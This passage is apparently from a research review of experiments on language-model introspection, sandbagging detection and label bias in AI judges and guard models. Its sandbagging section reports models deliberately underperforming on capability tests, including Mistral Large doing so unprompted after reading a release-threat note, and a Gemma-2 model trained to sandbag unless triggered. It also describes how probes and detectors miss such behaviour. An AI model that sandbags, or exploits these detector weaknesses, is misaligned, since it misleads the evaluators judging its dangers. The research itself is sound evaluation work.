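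In the strength task, the researchers inject the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, and the model has to say which injection is stronger. They then swap the strengths and ask again. Accuracy reached 83%, compared with 50% for chance. Both tasks worked only when the injection was in an early layer, whereas detection in Lindsey's experiments was most common when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the model.

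As in the original test, the right answer in these tasks depends on something inside the model, because the visible text is the same wherever the injection goes. But the prompt already states that there was an injection, and the model cannot answer that there wasn't one. A model could score 100% on localization and still be unable to tell an injection trial from an ordinary one.

The tasks may also be easier than introspection in Lindsey's sense. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer shifted its attention most toward the affected sentence. This could make the model more likely to answer with that sentence's number, even if it did not represent that its own state had changed. An odd word in the text might have a similar effect,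 and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that models cannot reliably distinguish such a word from an injected concept.

The highest scores come from the best combinations of layer and strength. In a later paper, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) also give averages over all the settings they tested. They then trained the models on localization with concept vectors and tested them on both tasks.

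| Model | Localization before training | Localization after | Strength before training | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |

Before training, even the largest model was only slightly better than chance at localization on average. Its accuracy was much higher at its best settings, and guessing would almost never produce that result in so many trials. This is evidence that the model had a narrow ability at those settings.

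The strength scores are odd because they are all below 50%. Every pair appears in both orders, so a model that ignored the injections would score about 50%. Llama 1B scored 30.2%, so it usually chose the weaker injection. Also training the models to name the concept raised this score to 52.2%. Hahami and colleagues describe this as the skill carrying over to a new task, but the model's average score had only risen from well below chance to about chance.

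Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided "yes" and "no" in another way. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a numbered list of nine concepts plus "no injection", asked which item they had injected, and shuffled the list so that a preference for a number would average out. They read the model's prediction two layers before the end. With the most informative prompt, the prediction was correct 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread.

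A push toward "yes" can't make a model pick the injected concept's number from a shuffled list. However, a trace of the concept may remain in the model's stored states and make it more likely to choose the matching option. Lederman and Mahowald raise this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their result does not show that the model recognizes the trace as an injection. Yes/no detection was at chance with the prompts that revealed the most about which concept was injected, so asking which concept is present is not a substitute for asking whether there was an injection.

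### Models trained to detect injections

Training can make yes/no detection much more reliable. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open-weight models with 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Before training, the models detected at most 8.1% of injections. Afterward, the best one, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% and named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. None of the seven models reported an injection when there was none.

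The lack of false positives shows only that the model doesn't always answer "yes". The tests with other vectors show that it also doesn't answer "yes" to every disturbance. Gemma 2 9B reported no detection for 94% of random noise vectors that were as large as concept vectors. It also missed nearly all concept vectors from methods that produced directions unlike those in its training, even when the vectors were the same size. It had apparently learned to respond to a certain family of directions.

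The answers about noise also show how much the training shaped the reports. Injecting a random vector changes the model's state, so the literal answer to "did someone alter your activations?" would be "yes". Rivera and Africa count "no" as correct because they want the model to report meaningful concepts, and one-eighth of their training examples with injection prompts contained noise. The trained model therefore detects concept vectors well, but not changes to itself in general.

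These results show that a model can have a high detection rate without every disturbance pushing it toward "yes". They are weaker evidence about models without this training, because the training may have created the link between the vectors and the report. The training can also do considerable damage, as when Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school math problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A trained model might still lean toward "yes" on other questions when injected with a vector it has learned to detect. Asking it whether the Earth is flat during such an injection would test this.

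### What swapping the words would test

None of the experiments above keeps the detection question and replaces only "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels. The closest is a test in the 14-model study that asks "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", so that "no" is the right answer during an injection. But this also changes the question and adds a negation. The results were mixed. Injection moved Qwen-235B toward "no", as expected if the model were introspecting, but it also moved the model toward "no" on unrelated questions whose correct answer was "yes".

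In a direct swap, half of the prompts would use "cat" for a detected thought and "dog" for none, and the other half would reverse the labels. Half the difference between the two shifts is v, which measures how far injection moves the model toward reporting a detection, free of any preference for either word. If the effect disappeared with these labels, and the model could still use them, a push toward the word "yes" would be a good explanation for the original result.

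Even if the effect remained, it might not be introspection. Injection could strengthen verdict attachment, the pull toward affirming whatever a question proposes, or it could make the model less confident. Both changes would be part of v. For example, if the model normally favors the label for "not detected" by 4 logits and injection halves this preference, v is 2 even if the model has noticed nothing. The experiment would therefore need control questions that use the same labels and for which the model favors the negative answer about as strongly before injection.

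Arbitrary labels would also add the risk that injection disrupts the binding between each label and its meaning. If that happened, the model's preference would shrink toward zero under both assignments, which would again look like a detection. Asking a very easy question with the same labels during the injection would show whether the model could still use them.

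## Can a model report on its own states when the categories mean nothing?

Concept injection adds something foreign to a model's state. Researchers can instead measure the state without changing it and ask the model to predict the measurement. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method based on neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a live readout of it.

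### Labels made from the model's own activations

The experiment used short first-person sentences from ETHICS, a dataset that marks each action as morally acceptable or not. The researchers ignored these marks when labeling a sentence and used the model's activations:

1. Run the model on the sentence and average its internal states at one layer over all the tokens. Call the result h.
2. Choose a direction w in the space of states and compute the score w·h, which measures how far the state lies along that direction.
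3. Label the sentence 1 if its score is above the median and 0 if it is below.

The model then received a series of labeled sentences and had to predict the label of a new sentence. The prompt described the label only as a score of the "activation of your brain".

One choice of w was a moral direction, taken from a probe trained to separate acceptable from unacceptable actions. The others were principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, ranked from most to least variation. Most of these have no obvious meaning. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels better with more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on early principal components than on later ones.

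Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that the model can monitor its own activations, because the activations define the right answer. A linear classifier with full access to those activations did much better than the model, so they concluded that the model can report only a small part of its internal activity.

But the model may not need to monitor anything. If w separates moral from immoral actions, the labels nearly match the dataset's moral marks. The model can then learn from the examples that immoral actions get a 0, which is ordinary classification with arbitrary labels, like learning that "foo" marks a favorable review. Ji-An and colleagues did not claim that their method reveals more self-monitoring than ordinary learning from examples does.

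### Shuffling the categories

Singh and colleagues tested this objection by training the probe on 900 sentences whose moral marks they had shuffled, then using the probe's direction to label other sentences.

The shuffle redefines the categories instead of renaming them. "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" would normally get different labels, but after the shuffle they may get the same one, for no reason a reader could state. The new labels still depend on the model's state, so a system that could read h and knew w would get every one right.

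Llama 3.1 8B and 70B scored well above chance on the original labels. Their accuracy on the new labels fell close to the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the more common label. Trouble with the digits can't explain the drop, because the models used the same digits successfully in the original task.

### What the words alone reveal

For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. They averaged these vectors over each sentence, which preserved information about its words but not their order. With 100 to 400 training examples, the classifiers usually predicted the labels at least as well as the language model did with the same number of examples in its prompt.

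An observer who never sees the deeper layers can therefore match the model, so the model's success is not evidence of special access to them. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues similarly propose counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. However, the classifiers don't show whether the model based its predictions on the words, its deeper states or both.

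Singh and colleagues also state their requirement in terms of information: the text should carry little information about the label, and the state should carry a lot. Strictly speaking, an undisturbed model can't meet this requirement, because the text determines the state and the state determines the label. Anyone with the model's weights could therefore compute even the shuffled labels from the text, though shuffling does make them much harder to learn from examples.

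### Predicting which belief is stronger

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) applied the method to conflicts between what a model has learned and what is in its prompt. For example, a prompt might include the claim that the capital of France is New York, followed by a question about what the capital is.

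To measure how strongly the model represented each answer, the researchers copied internal states from its reasoning into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x". They then checked whether the model's continuation mentioned Paris or New York. An answer's belief dominance is the share of copied states that produced it. The researchers sorted these shares into low, medium and high, showed the model 30 labeled examples, and asked it to predict the level for new questions.

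Singh and colleagues tried to predict the same levels from the input embeddings of two names: the subject of the question and the false answer. Their classifier had no information about the rest of the prompt. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set, where chance is 33%.

| Belief dominance to predict | Language model | Classifier given two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 47% | 49% |
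| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 39% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 45% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 41% | 50% |

The comparison favors the classifier, which learned from 450 questions while the language model had 30 examples. Even so, the names alone predict much of what the models predicted. Singh and colleagues suggest that name frequency may be the reason, since how common a name is affects both how well a model recalls facts about it and how readily the model follows the prompt.

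Further tests in the current version of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' paper come closest to a reply. In one, Llama and Gemma each predicted both models' levels on 356 questions where those levels differed, and each did better on its own levels. Both models got the same questions, so neither the names nor a difference in difficulty between the two sets of levels can easily explain this. But a model may learn a rule more easily when the rule comes from its own features, and Singh and colleagues argue that such an advantage follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection.

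In another test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected a state that represented the false answer and left the text unchanged. The predicted level moved by an average of 0.52 steps in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 for an unrelated answer. A system that used only the text could not have responded to the injection. However, injecting "New York" may have much the same effect as mentioning New York more emphatically, and the researchers accept that ordinary processing of the injected content could explain the shift.

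### Changing the text and not the state

Singh and colleagues did the reverse with the concept injection test. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they tell the model in the prompt, for instance, that it is obsessed with sushi and that everything relates to it, but do not change its activations. The models answered with 1 for no injection and 2 for an injection, so a bias toward the word "yes" could not produce a detection.

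Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on ordinary trials, but it reported one on 10.9% of trials with a real injection and on 48.5% of gaslight trials, in which a sentence in the prompt plants an obsession. Llama 3.1 8B reported one on 19.6% of ordinary trials, 35.8% of injection trials and 32.9% of gaslight trials. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anything unusual, not specifically a change in their activations. This is plausible, but the models had no way to report a manipulated prompt, and a planted obsession is arguably closer to an injected thought than to no intervention.

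The researchers therefore ran a version with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers under one of the two wordings they tried.

| Type of trial | Answered "no intervention" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

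Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model split the real injections almost evenly between the two kinds of interference. However, when the model reported any interference, it chose "injection" more often on injection trials (52%) than on gaslight trials (38%). That could be a weak ability to tell them apart, but the figures come from the layer and strength that gave the best results, and rates varied widely between concepts.

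The gaslight row suggests a different problem. In gaslight trials the manipulation is visible in the prompt, so the model only has to read it, but it answered correctly just 27.7% of the time. Since the model failed this easy control task, its confusion about real injections may come from poor handling of the three-way question, and is weak evidence about introspection.

### Why did accuracy collapse?

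The collapse under shuffled categories has two possible explanations. Singh and colleagues argue that the original success came from the meaning of the sentences, so the models had little information to use once that meaning was gone. This explanation is simple, and the results with input embeddings support it.

The shuffled direction may instead have been too hard to learn, even for a model with some access to its own states. On the moral task, the model only has to pick out a distinction it already represents. A probe can fit shuffled marks only by combining many small, accidental differences between sentences, so its direction depends on many features that the model would not otherwise need to combine.

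A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the label depends equally on *k* independent, normally distributed features of the state, and a learner can read all of them perfectly. It sees *N* examples and gives each feature a weight equal to the average product of that feature and the label, counted as +1 or −1. Its accuracy on new cases is then about

1 − arccos(√(2N / (2N + πk))) / π

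| Features that matter | 32 examples | 256 examples | 499 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 92% | 94% |
| 100 | 63% | 79% | 84% |
| 900 | 55% | 63% | 67% |

The longest prompts in Singh and colleagues' test had 499 examples. If 900 features mattered, even a model that read its states perfectly would reach only 67%, and one that read them less clearly could easily stay near the baseline. The number of relevant features is unknown, and real features overlap, so these figures show only that the problem could be serious.

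Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Qwen2.5 model, giving the probe more training sentences than the state has dimensions, and accuracy was again low. This addresses the concern that the original probe had too few sentences to determine a direction. But the new probe also learned from random marks, so its direction was probably no easier for the model to learn.

Other experiments show that a model can fail to report information that its states contain. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. Early in the model's training, a linear probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.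 The probe learned from 288 labeled trials and the model saw no examples, so the model may have failed early on partly because it did not understand the question. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that eight open-weight models could not tell whether their computation had been altered, although their internal states contained the information needed to tell.

Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether models can control their activations. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object that a model in those experiments could guess from the text what it was supposed to control. To prevent this, they have the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score computed from its internal state, without knowing what the score measures. The effects were small and inconsistent across four models. Again, the models may be unable to control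 their states, or 50 scores may be too few for them to work out the rule.

### An experiment that could separate the two readings

A better test would compare the model with two other learners given the same number of examples, one that sees only the text and one that sees the model's states at the layer that defines the labels. If the learner with the states also scored near the baseline, the task would be too hard and the model's failure would mean little. If that learner did well and the text-only learner did badly, a low score for the model would support Singh and colleagues' reading.

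The text learner should be strong, ideally a closely related language model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) uses this standard, counting a model as introspecting only if it predicts itself better than another model with nearly identical knowledge would.

Directions that are easy to learn from the states but hard to learn from the text may be rare. Experimenters can get around this by changing the state while the text stays the same:

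1. Choose an arbitrary direction and show the model one neutral sentence many times.
2. Each time, push the model's state one way or the other along that direction at random, and label the two pushes 0 and 1.
3. Push the state again and ask for the label.
4. Swap the two digits in half of the prompts, so that a push that directly favors one digit doesn't raise average accuracy.

The text learner would perform at chance by design. The learner with access to the states would need to find only one direction, and the experimenter could make that easier with a stronger push. Every trial includes a push, so noticing a disturbance would not help the model.

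*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows why it matters to change a model's internal signals directly. Models fine-tuned to report these signals did well on ordinary inputs, but their reports followed the signals poorly when the researchers changed the signals. Adding such changes to training fixed most of the problem.

Success on the proposed test would show that the model can use information about its state that is not in the text. Singh and colleagues would not call this introspection on that basis alone, because every layer of a model uses the states of earlier layers. They require a process that represents a state as a state. For example, a component that responds to unusually large activations could make the sentence "my activations were altered" more likely without representing an alteration. To rule this out, they suggest testing the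 model on large activations that nobody has altered and on alterations that leave the activations at their normal size.

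## Does a sandbagging model avoid right answers or favour certain letters?

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. Developers and governments use such tests to judge whether a model is dangerous, so a model that hides a dangerous skill could look safer than it is. We can't identify sandbagging from a low score alone, because a model that lacks the skill also scores low. But a score can be too low for ignorance to explain.

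### Tests for feigned illness

Psychologists face a similar problem with people who pretend to be ill or disabled. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed the suspect two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the suspect almost certainly knew the right answers.

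Memory tests can use the same logic. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes one in which people see 50 drawings and then pick each one out from a pair. Someone guessing would get about 25 right, and would score 18 or lower only about 3% of the time.

A score well below chance on a forced-choice test is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but a score at chance doesn't show that the test-taker is honest. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a substantial proportion of people who feign an impairment answer at random, so the test misses them.

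The logic also gets weaker with more options. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions on a ten-option test and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is

- answering honestly: k + (1 − k)/10
- avoiding every answer it knows: (1 − k)/10

A model that scores 38% when it answers honestly has a *k* of about 0.31, so it would score 6.9% if it avoided every answer it knew. That is only three points below the 10% it would get by guessing. On a two-option test, the same *k* would put it 16 points below chance.

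### Why one letter gives a chance score

The test fails completely if a model hides its knowledge by settling on certain letters. Ovcharov's calculation for a model that ignores content applies here too. It multiplies how often the model chooses each letter by how often that letter is right, then adds the results. If each of ten letters is right a tenth of the time, the expected score is 10% whichever letters the model prefers. For example, a model that always answers E is right only on the tenth of questions whose answer is E, so it scores the same as a guesser even if it knows every answer.

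A model that chooses letters without regard to the content of the options can't be expected to score lower than the share of right answers at the rarest letter. A score well below that share is therefore evidence that the model is using the content. But a low score on an unbalanced test could be a false alarm. If the right answer were never E, a model that always answered E would score zero without avoiding right answers.

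### The first test on language models

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the method on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Cacioli gives the pilot's scale as 7 to 9 billion parameters, although Phi has only 3.8 billion. Cacioli preregistered the study, publishing the plan before collecting the data. The models answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) from MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark.

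The experiment had four conditions. The first was an ordinary instruction to answer the question. The second was an instruction to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. The third used several other prompts, such as a request for the option least likely to be correct. The last was a warning that the test was important, with no instruction to do badly.

Cacioli planned to continue with the method only if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10% when the models were told to underperform. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama in law.

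When told to underperform, Qwen and Phi gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama changed many more answers, and its choices moved toward E (31.8%) and F (26.1%). The instruction raised Llama's accuracy by 32.7 points on physics questions whose right answer was E and lowered it by 22.7 points on those whose right answer was A.

The wording of the instruction may explain part of this result. A weaker model would still score at chance or above, so a model that imitated one perfectly would not fall below chance. Both Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when told to pick the option least likely to be correct. Qwen then scored between 2.4% and 12.0%, and Phi between 3.0% and 8.4%.

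Qwen's 3.0% in physics is even lower than the 7.4% that the formula above predicts from its honest score. The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing, but a model that can't identify the right answer may still recognize a clearly wrong option.

### Rotating the options

The pilot kept each question's options in a fixed order, so Llama might have chosen E and F because MMLU-Pro puts tempting wrong answers there. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli tested this with the same models and 2,000 questions, moving each question's options along by a random number of places. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so an option labelled E might become H.

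When told to underperform, Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions with the options in their original order and 49.9% after the rotation. The shares for F and G changed by less than a percentage point. The arrangement of the options in the dataset therefore can't explain the preference. E's share was much higher than in the pilot, which used the same model and questions, so the exact size of the preference seems to depend on details of the set-up.

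Individual answers were less stable than the totals. Llama chose the same letter in both orders on 37.3% of the questions and the same option, under its new letter, on 19.7%. On the other 43.0% it did neither. Cacioli had planned to conclude that the model was following position only if it chose the same letter on more than 50% of the questions, so the preregistered result was ambiguous.

That threshold was too strict, because a model that ignored the questions and drew letters at random with Llama's frequencies would repeat its letter only about 31% of the time. But it would choose the same option again on only about 8% of the questions. Llama did so on 19.7%, so the content of the options evidently still affected its answers.

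Llama's accuracy after the rotation also suggests this. If it had ignored the content, its accuracy on questions whose right answer was at E would have equalled its overall rate of choosing E.

| Letter | How often Llama chose it overall | How often Llama chose it when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| E | 49.9% | 72.1% |
| F | 17.5% | 33.3% |
| G | 12.8% | 34.0% |

Llama chose each of these letters more often when it marked the right answer, whereas a model avoiding right answers would have chosen it less often. So Llama favored certain letters, but its answers still reflected some of its knowledge, which is why it scored 21.7% rather than 10%.

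This preference could also make a model seem to avoid right answers when it doesn't. Llama's accuracy was 4.3% on questions whose right answer was at A. Someone who tested it only on those questions would find a score well below chance and might wrongly conclude that it was avoiding answers it knew.

### The instruction and the model both matter

Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, compared six instructions for getting Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to do badly. One was to identify the answer most likely to be correct and then choose a different one. This should have produced scores below chance, but Llama-3-8B chose the letter I on 99.9% of the questions and scored 9.9%, almost exactly the score expected from always choosing one letter. Llama-3.1-8B chose I on 87.4% and scored 12.8%.

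Both models also chose the letter I every time the prompt described the answer format but contained no question. They may have defaulted to one letter because they couldn't follow a two-step instruction. With the more general instruction to underperform, Llama-3 favored E and Llama-3.1 favored G, so even closely related models can prefer different letters.

Some larger models do score below chance. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models a prompt that encouraged wrong answers. The table shows the scores implied by their results on MMLU, WMDP (questions about hazardous knowledge) and ARC (school science questions). Chance is about 25%.

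| Model | MMLU | WMDP | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 14.5% | 6.5% |
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 24.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 30.3% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 48.8% | 47.5% |

A preference for certain letters could explain Llama's 6.5% score on ARC only if one letter were almost never right. The model much more likely recognized right answers and avoided them. These scores don't show whether it also favored certain letters among the wrong answers.

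A test for below-chance accuracy can miss a sandbagging model that has kept much of its ability, as Mistral's MMLU results show. The model scored 24.3%, about what it would get by guessing. When Niyigaba and colleagues switched off a small set of attention heads, chosen because their connections to related heads weakened most during sandbagging, accuracy rose to 53.0%. Switching off random heads left it at about 22%.

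An experimenter can also accidentally ask for a chance score. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues told Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to get about three quarters of the answers wrong, which is the result of random guessing on a four-option test. They told Phi-3 models to get the vast majority wrong. Phi-3-medium must have scored below 10% on science questions, because adding random noise to its weights multiplied its accuracy by 10.3, and accuracy can't exceed 100%.

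Training can also make a model score near chance. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a version of Gemma-2 trained to sandbag. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions is near random unless the prompt contains a trigger.

Another check compares the pattern of a model's right and wrong answers with the pattern expected at its level of ability. Failing easy questions while passing hard ones would be suspicious. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that this kind of check caught models that sandbagged selectively but mostly missed those that underperformed uniformly.

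### Separating the letter from its place

Cacioli's rotation moved the options but left the letters in order, so E was always fifth. Cacioli acknowledges that the experiment therefore can't show whether Llama favoured the letter E or the fifth position. Research on ordinary tests doesn't settle this. Zheng and colleagues, who developed the PriDe correction, attributed the bias mainly to the letters, whereas Ovcharov found that position mattered more than the label on the Ukrainian exam for judges.

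An experimenter could separate the two by shuffling the letters independently of the options, as Wong and colleagues did. Over the whole test, each letter should appear equally often in each position, and the right answer should appear equally often with each letter and in each position. The table shows what three simple kinds of model would do on such a test with ten options.

| How the model answers | Chooses letter E | Chooses fifth place | Accuracy |
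|---|---|---|---|
| Picks E half the time, otherwise another letter at random | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Picks the fifth option half the time, otherwise another place at random | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Picks a wrong answer at random | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Real models probably combine these habits. The experimenter could estimate each one by giving every option a score,

score = a(place) + b(letter) + c·R

where R is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A negative *c* would mean that the model avoids right answers. Llama's *c* in the rotation experiment was apparently positive. Running the same test with an ordinary instruction would show which preferences the model already had.

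A further test could replace the letters with unrelated words. The letters A to J have a familiar order, so E suggests the middle of the list wherever it appears, and unrelated words would remove that association. Cacioli suggests neutral labels as a follow-up, but no published sandbagging test seems to use them in place of either letters or "yes" and "no".

The new labels would have to be neutral. *ABCD* (2026), a study of ordinary multiple-choice tests, suggests that even "X" can introduce a bias, since people often use it to mark wrong answers.

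Poor binding would be another problem, because it can hide avoidance. Suppose a model chooses the right option only 2.4% of the time, as Qwen did in economics, but then gives the label of its chosen option only 60% of the time and otherwise picks another label at random. Its accuracy would be

0.6 × 2.4% + 0.4 × 97.6%/9 = 5.8%

The score moves toward chance even though the model avoids right answers as strongly as before. An easy task with the same labels would reveal the problem, but the experimenter should tell the model to answer honestly, since a model told to underperform might fail the easy questions on purpose.

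### Probes for sandbagging

A probe reads the model's internal states, so it might detect sandbagging whichever letters the model chooses. But when the prompt tells the model to underperform, that instruction also affects those states, so the probe can separate honest from sandbagging examples by detecting the instruction or any reasoning in which the model mentions its plan.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested whether probes for sandbagging, flattery and bias still work when the text that gives the behavior away is removed. Removing it lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show the behavior without mentioning it. For sandbagging, the probes had an AUROC of 0.51 on these models, compared with 0.89 when the revealing text was present. Much of the probes' apparent success at detecting sandbagging therefore probably came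 from detecting words about it.

Detectors that read only the text can fail in a similar way. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested one in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. It caught 89% of sandbagging responses when the honest and deceptive examples came from different models, but 2% when both came from the same model, because it had learned to recognize which model wrote the text.

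A probe's result can also depend on which part of the response it reads. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* includes examples of models lying in role-play and of models sandbagging. A later test with Llama-3.2-3B trained probes on the role-play examples and applied them to 912 responses from the sandbagging data. When a probe averaged the internal states over the whole response, its AUROC was 0.221, so it usually gave honest answers the higher deception score. Averaging over only the last four tokens gave an AUROC of 0.577.

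Replacing each response with one fixed sentence that stated the same answer raised AUROC to 0.428 for the whole-response probe and lowered it to 0.385 for the four-token probe.

Most of the sandbagging examples came from one question set and most of the honest ones from another, so classifying examples by question set alone would give an AUROC of 0.946. A probe could do well on these data by recognizing the subject of the question, and the results don't show whether any of the probes did this.

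Most of the experiments on letters and probes used small models that were told to underperform. Sandbagging learned in training may be harder to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something about themselves, including some that did badly on math questions in English but not in other languages. Two kinds of probe and a detector based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the original models to lie. On the trained models, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance.

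A judge model that read the trained models' reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. The method may therefore work less well on a model that doesn't write down its plans.

Examples of models sandbagging without being told to are rare. Tice and colleagues found one in Mistral Large, which got only two thirds of 30 math problems right after reading a note that developers would not release a model that was too good at arithmetic. Its accuracy returned to normal when they removed a phrase about monitoring from the prompt. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, searched its past tests of many models for overt signs of sandbagging and found none.

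## How do label words affect AI judges and safety classifiers?

Researchers and companies now use language models for many jobs like that of Cooney and colleagues' judge. A judge grades another model's work, for example by choosing the better of two answers or, in Huang's study, by recording the decision stated in a free-text answer. A guard model classifies a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Label bias in a judge can change which system wins a comparison, and in a guard it can change which messages the software blocks.

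### From a verdict to a score

Software can find a model's verdict by searching its written answer for a label. This is simple, but it can fail when one label contains another. In an experiment described in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the judge's labels included "CORRECT" and "INCORRECT", and the software looked for "CORRECT" first. That search also matched "INCORRECT", so the software recorded 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones. A search for "safe" can misread "unsafe" in the same way.

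Alternatively, the software can skip the writing and compare the logits of the permitted labels as candidates for the first token. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, get a guard model's probabilities in this way, by applying the softmax function to the label tokens alone. With two labels,

P("unsafe") = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

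where D is the logit of "unsafe" minus that of "safe". This method is cheap and always produces a permitted answer. But it ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so a model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.2% and "safe" 0.1% gets the same score, 67%, as a model that gives them 60% and 30%.

### When the first token is not a verdict

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested what happens when software extracts a verdict from a judge that was about to write something else. They gave five open-weight judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, pairs of answers in both orders and told them to reply with exactly one character. On JudgeBench, a set of mostly technical questions, the three Qwen3 judges failed to begin with a verdict in at least one order on 12% to 49% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the labels. The figure was under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B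 and Phi-3.5-mini.

The researchers compared the forced reading with the verdict the judge reached when it could write at length. They measured position bias by the flip rate. With only two answers, a flip means the judge chose the same position in both orders.

On the 924 pairs without an opening verdict, the forced reading flipped 89.7% of the time and the written verdict 47.5%. In 827 of the 829 forced flips, the reading favored whichever answer came first, so the forced reading mostly reflected the order of the answers.

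The 42-point difference applies only to those pairs. The largest gap over a whole benchmark was 22 points, for Qwen3-8B with the labels "X" and "Y". The table shows how this judge's results on JudgeBench changed with the labels. The last column uses the first token if it was a verdict and the written answer otherwise.

| Labels | Opened with a verdict in both orders | Flip rate, forced reading | Flip rate, written answer where needed |
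|---|---|---|---|
| X / Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |
| A / B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| 1 / 2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |

Even with the better method, changing two characters in the prompt changed the flip rate by 27 points. The labels "X" and "Y" gave the lowest flip rate. The judge also wrote other text before its verdict most often with these labels, so reasoning first may have helped.

A judge that gives its verdict first can also reach a different conclusion in the reasoning that follows. Qwen3-4B opened with one letter and then concluded in favor of the other in 5.5% of the cases checked, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in none of 300 cases.

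### Why accuracy hardly moved

The choice of reading changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions that Villuri and colleagues tested, and by 6.7 points at most. To see how this fits with such a large change in position bias, suppose that a judge sees every pair in both orders. If its verdict flips, it is right exactly once. If F is the flip rate and r is the share of the other pairs that it gets right, then

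accuracy = F/2 + (1 − F)·r

When r is one half, accuracy is 50% regardless of the flip rate. On the pairs where the judges didn't open with a verdict, they were close to chance whichever way the researchers read the answer. Always choosing the first answer is as accurate as guessing, but it produces far more flips.

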